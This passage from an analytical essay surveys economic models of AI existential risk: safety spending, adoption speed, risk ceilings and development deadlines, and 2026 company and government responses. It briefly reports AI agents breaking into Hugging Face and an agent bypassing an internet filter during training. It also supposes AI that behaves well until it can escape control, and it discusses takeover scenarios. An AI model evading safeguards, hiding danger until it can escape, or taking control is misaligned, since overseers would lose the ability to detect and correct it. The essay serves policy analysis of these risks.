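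### Is the danger temporary?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are living through a uniquely dangerous but temporary period. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he emphasises that people have mostly asserted this idea without a strong defence.

The answer affects how valuable it is to prevent a catastrophe now. If the hazard is 0.2% a year forever, the world will last another 500 years on average, and removing all risk for the next ten years would add ten years to that average. If the hazard will soon fall close to zero, surviving the next ten years might instead secure a future of millions of years. Harris's *Summary* (2023) outlines Thorstad's paper challenging the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

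Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that hoping for a safe future isn't evidence for one, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a reason to expect it. Thorstad has criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier version of their model, but they believe the current one avoids his criticism. The main difference is that the earlier model made risk depend on how many goods people produce, while the current one makes it depend on the level of technology. The earlier assumption suits pollution better than AI, because once someone knows how to build a dangerous AI, one copy may do as much harm as a hundred.

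Changing the source of the danger doesn't show that the danger will end. The curve still depends on policy responding to wealth and on precautions being able to keep up with technology (β above α). If no amount of spending can control a technology that anyone can copy, people may want more safety as they get richer but be unable to buy it.

The benefits in these models also take decades or centuries to appear, while many people expect AGI within decades. One commenter on leopold's post pointed out that if AI causes a catastrophe in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth will never arrive. An economic transformation would shorten the wait, since at 10% growth the world economy would grow as much in five years as it would in 25 years at 2%. But a government that needs eight years to pass a law would then finish three years after the economy reached that size, instead of 17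 years before.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for higher living standards, whereas a person who cared only about survival would choose the growth rate with the least risk. In his simplest model, using advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The model implies that people should stop using it once a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption. The threshold of 10 is the growth rate divided by the annual chance of extinction.

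| γ | How long to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by hazard is only 5. A year of life in the United States is already worth six times consumption, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both hazards, and the large difference between the results is a good reason not to rely on a precise answer.

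If γ is 2, people today already have a well-being of 6 out of a possible 7 on Jones's scale, so they should accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction to become infinitely rich. Poorer people have more to gain, so they may reasonably accept risks that richer people reject.

Jones finds an important exception if AI also prevents disease and ageing, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Jones's model then justifies much more risk. A person with 40 years left who could gain another 40 might accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death if they cared only about expected years of life. Someone who also values future generations would have to weigh the loss of those generations against these benefits.

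His model is about how far to take a risky technology, not how fast. Each step carries the same risk at any speed, so the model corresponds to a ζ of 1. It also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in earlier work on growth and risk, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain dangerous even if nobody used advanced AI.

### How much to spend on safety

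After deciding to develop AI, people can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. If AI has a 1% chance of killing someone, avoiding that risk is worth up to $100,000 to them, which is more than a year of US output per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

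A willingness to pay is useful only if the money can buy safety. Jones writes the best level of spending as

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of output to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180, the result is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its output.

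Jones's full model gives higher figures. In the main case, the risk is a one-time 1% after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is still 8.3%. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the average best share is above 8%. In some cases it is zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending has little effect.

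These results count only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more prevention, without appealing to the distant future.

The weakest part of the calculation is effectiveness, because nobody knows how much safety another billion dollars would buy. Much of the money might just raise the salaries of the same few researchers. But Jones's typical answer of 1% or more is so far above what the world appears to spend that effectiveness would have to be very low to justify current spending. This supports Shulman's view that no planner is making these decisions well. It also means growth could greatly reduce risk if governments began to spend even a modest part of what their citizens' lives are worth on safety.

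People can make those choices only while they remain in control. Growiec and Prettner consider what might follow if transformative AI took control, either because people gradually handed over decisions or because the AI pursued its own aims. In their best scenario, "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human flourishing perfectly and a fully automated economy makes people vastly better off.

Cornucopia shows that losing control need not mean extinction. But the wealth effect can protect people only if growth increases safety spending before AGI takes control, because after a takeover their willingness to pay for safety no longer decides policy.

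### What experts expect

Surveys give some idea of how large the risk might be, though they can't test any of these models. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. With a risk of 5% instead of 1%, Jones's rough formula implies spending about 8% of output on safety. But AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI's effects on society, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

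In a 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge which scenario was responsible. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a gradual loss of influence to AI, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely. The survey predates ChatGPT and the AI agents of 2026, so it is mainly of historical interest.

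It also doesn't divide the risk into periods before and after AGI. War and misuse can happen in either period, and a loss of influence might begin in one and become permanent in the other. The timing matters because two experts who both give a total risk of 5% could reasonably disagree about whether to welcome an economic boom. One might put nearly all of the danger in a long period of state risk before AGI and want that period to be short, while the other might put it in a single dangerous step and want developers to take that step slowly.

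## Whether governments and companies can adapt in time

Developers will take a dangerous step slowly only if they choose to, or if someone can make them. An economic transformation before AGI might help by giving governments and companies practice with powerful AI and showing them what can go wrong. But it might also happen faster than they can learn, or make AI too profitable to restrain.

### Would smaller transformations serve as warnings?

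Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether smaller transformations would come before one on the scale of the industrial revolution, and they recommend preparing for both possibilities. They think AI could change society as much as electricity did, but in far less time, because it runs on computers and networks that people already have. Governments might struggle to adapt to a change that fast, even if it were no larger than the one electricity brought.

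A warning helps only if people act on it before the larger danger arrives. Suppose each year of widespread AI use brings a 20% chance of an accident bad enough to make governments change the law, and changing it takes three years. If AGI arrives in ten years, the accident has to happen in the first seven for the law to change in time, and the chance of that is 79%. If AGI arrives in five years, the accident has to happen in the first two, and the chance falls to 36%.

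Lessons from earlier AI problems also help only if they apply to the later danger. Developers learned something about controlling agents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that should still be useful with AGI. Governments dealing with a wave of job losses would learn a lot about unemployment insurance but very little about controlling AI.

A long period without accidents could be misleading. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a type of AI is dangerous. If a dangerous type would have a 50% chance of causing a visible accident each year, five years without an accident lower the 20% to less than 1%. But if a dangerous type would behave well until it could escape control, and so would have only a 5% chance of causing a visible accident each year, five years without one lower the 20% only to about 16%.

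### The economics of going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each sector can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors using it then can't switch back. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

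In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology by then can't give it up. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The best pace would reach every sector in about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

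In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that the harm from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging. More of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of them. This result requires the harm in each sector to be larger than the benefit. If the harm is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

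The 40-year figure also depends on the new technology starting out no better than the old one, so that almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. By the paper's formula, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years at the lower growth rate, or about 9 at the higher one. AI that already did some jobs much better than existing tools would justify earlier adoption.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network. A tax at the same rate in every sector can't correct the order of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting the least dangerous sectors use the technology freely while the others wait for evidence that it is safe.

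People learn much less by waiting if harms appear only once they use AI. Gans (2024) makes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, a harm of 4 in each. People value the second period at 90% of the first. If they can't learn anything, they should use AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%.

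If using AI everywhere would reveal the harm, and people could then stop, it is worth trying when the chance of harm is at most about 39%, because the information is worth the possible loss in the first period. The draft's printed formula gives a higher figure, but that figure does not follow from the draft's own payoffs. If people can't stop, immediate full use is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15%. Above that, they should start smaller or not at all.

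Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning and assume that scaling up a technology can't be undone. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator limits the technology to the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and changes the limit as evidence arrives.

A company may choose to stay below the limit, perhaps because it expects bad news. That caution can only help, because the company has more to gain from scaling up than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across the possibilities they consider. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. In their framework, going slowly can also allow time to develop vaccines, laws or safety methods that make the technology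 less harmful.

| Model | How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Only in some sectors | Start slowly and speed up if nothing goes wrong |
| Gans, first case | By using AI | Yes | Adopt quickly unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, second case | By using AI | No | Adopt quickly only if harm is unlikely |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both | No | Limit the speed and adjust the limit |

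In all these models, someone is still around to change policy after the harm appears. This is a reasonable assumption for fraud, job losses or a failed payment system. But nobody can learn from human extinction, so evidence about that danger has to come from tests or smaller accidents.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, describes four ways the US government could slow AI companies down:

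- Pause improvements to the most capable models, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research.
- Let companies use only models at least nine months old to do AI research.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, perhaps at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate it.

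Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research. A company that secretly used that computing power to make its models more capable would have to share the results with its rivals. The AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option in principle, because it rewards companies for reducing risk rather than just for going slowly. But it relies on assessors correctly estimating the risk of events that have never happened, and companies would press them for lower estimates. Even the 1% cap is far looser than American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

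A government that caps risk may also want to limit delay, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper, examines whether a government can promise both. Its scenario begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The government allows up to 12 months of delay, so the transition can take up to 30 months.

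Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2<sup>5.8</sup> is roughly 57. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the paper assumes, it would take longer than 30 months, and no policy could satisfy both promises.

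The company also has to build the AI, which leaves less computing power for safety. The paper's solution is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed under the original assumptions. Customers receive no AI services from the company for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13% of the services they would have had over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial research also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1% of those services.

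The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permissible delay come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same example. The project judged that risk assessments and caps might reduce the 75% to about 40%, and the paper treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. The model therefore assumes that a pause would work, so it can't be evidence that one would.

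Its arithmetic still helps show what such a promise requires. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models.

The plan also depends on using lessons from early models to protect people from later ones. If half of those lessons became useless as AI improved, safety research would have to be more productive than the paper assumes. Practice before AGI may also be less useful for this reason. If half the lessons are lost and more capable models triple the productivity of safety research, the best time for a year-long pause is about nine months into the scenario. Anyone who waited that long would have to be ready to pause, since three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

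### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies reacted to the incidents of 2026 within weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

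Despite these pauses, an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training on 20 September. The company then said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI still built a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI Security Institute had tested by December.

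People inside the industry were already asking for more than temporary pauses. The Institute for Progress reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down could gain a year or two for safety work. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and then cooperation between countries.

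Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A company gives up much less by agreeing that everyone should slow down than by slowing down before its competitors do.

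On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies can't be sued for breaking it. Even if they all keep to it, the accord may not slow the race to develop AI, since safety audits alone did not slow the race in Gan's model of competing labs. On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

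States have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline. These laws should make warnings harder to hide, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

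Incident reporting also requires a clear definition of what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, it still hadn't settled which incidents counted. The institute sees a similar weakness in a proposed federal framework for AI. A government agency would have to test advanced models before release but couldn't block them. A company could release its model if the agency missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would barely delay releases.

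The European Union has binding rules for AI but has postponed some of them. Duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in certain products. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold during the 16-month delay to December 2027. At the AI Security Institute's more recent estimate of 4.2 months, it would grow about fourteenfold.

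This delay matters more for everyday harms than for catastrophe, because the EU has separate rules for the most capable general models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the scope of this duty is legally uncertain.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Does it slow development? |
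|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | No | For a few weeks, or until the company resumes |
| White House accord | No | Not directly |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Not directly |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Yes | Only if compliance delays a company |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | From December 2027 | They mainly affect how people use AI |

On this record, companies can respond quickly to a warning, and governments can make them disclose more. But no government has set a speed limit or a maximum level of risk, and each company still decides when to end its own pause. The pauses also followed visible incidents, so they are only weak evidence of what a company would do about a danger that had not yet caused harm.

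### When the economy depends on AI companies

A transformation would give governments more experience with AI but also more to lose by restraining it. Suppose a pause costs the United States 1% of a year's output, or about $300 billion, and reduces the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones uses, that reduction is worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans. But voters would notice the lost output before the next election and would not see any catastrophe the pause prevented.

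Share prices make it harder for governments to pause or restrict AI. Much of the recent growth in American consumer spending has come from households whose shares have risen in value. If a pause lowered AI share prices, even shops and restaurants that don't use AI could lose customers. Pension funds would lose money too, and governments would collect less tax on capital gains. As more AI companies sell shares to the public, more voters will have a financial reason to oppose restrictions.

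AI companies can also spend their money on politics. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. It later chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional election. New York passed the law despite this opposition, but such spending could make other politicians more cautious, and a boom would give companies much more to spend.

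Some lobbying favors regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, by OpenAI, argues that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone has good reason to want a rule that also binds its competitors. It may also prefer one national law to fifty state laws, especially if the national law is weaker.

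O'Neill and colleagues blame an economic system organised around endless growth, in which competition and profit reward speed over safety. They propose treating AI as a shared resource, capping the use of natural resources, and favouring AI tools over agents that act on their own. They also claim that developing AGI in such an economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't follow, because a company can pursue growth without training its model to do the same. Their argument about incentives is stronger, but replacing an economic system would probably take far longer than regulating a few companies.

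Restraining AI research does not require giving up the benefits of existing AI. The AI Futures Project's second option would require companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers, so sales of existing models could rise. Shareholders might still object, because much of an AI company's value depends on models it has not yet built. Voters who want cheaper medical advice or better software would have less reason to object.

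Governments may find it easier to prepare to restrain AI companies before the economy depends on them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI for now but build up the capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. Hiring people who can test models costs little and would be useful under almost any policy. Waiting to use that capacity is politically risky, because by the time the need is clear, the industry may be much larger and have many more shareholders and customers on its side.

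### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because building reliable products and reorganising work around them take much longer than inventing new AI methods. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in development but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious and give regulators time to respond.

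Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restricting who can have powerful AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce once many people know how to build a model. They also leave AI in the hands of a few companies, where a single failure or abuse of power can do more damage. And developers alone can't always make a model safe. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can still block fraudulent emails.

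Their account fits the economic data so far, which show that most American firms use AI little or not at all. It also fits many of the cyberattacks of 2026, which victims could have prevented with basic precautions or soon recovered from. Resilience measures like these are useful whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

The writer Scott Alexander replies in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption can be much faster than official procedures suggest. Many doctors already ask chatbots about their patients without waiting for a hospital to approve a product, and criminals don't wait for approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a doctor who consults a chatbot is still in charge of the treatment, which is very different from handing a hospital over to AI.

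Slow adoption offers less protection when the danger comes from inside an AI company. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. If that research accelerates, AGI could arrive while most firms are still deciding how to use the previous generation of models.

In that case, slow adoption would make society less prepared. If Gans is right that people discover many harms only by using AI, people who have barely adopted it will have discovered few of those harms by the time AGI arrives. Slow adoption leaves more time to adapt only if AI's capabilities also improve slowly, or if developers hold back their most capable models.

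Resilience might stop a smaller disaster from growing into a catastrophe, but it can't undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. Prevention has to work the first time for those dangers, which makes the case for restricting a few extremely capable systems much stronger than the case for restricting AI in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since found some agreement with their critics. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Alexander and several forecasters who expect much faster progress, they accept that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The two sides still disagree about how likely that is, but they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should be able to detect one. Growth statistics would give governments little help in detecting it.
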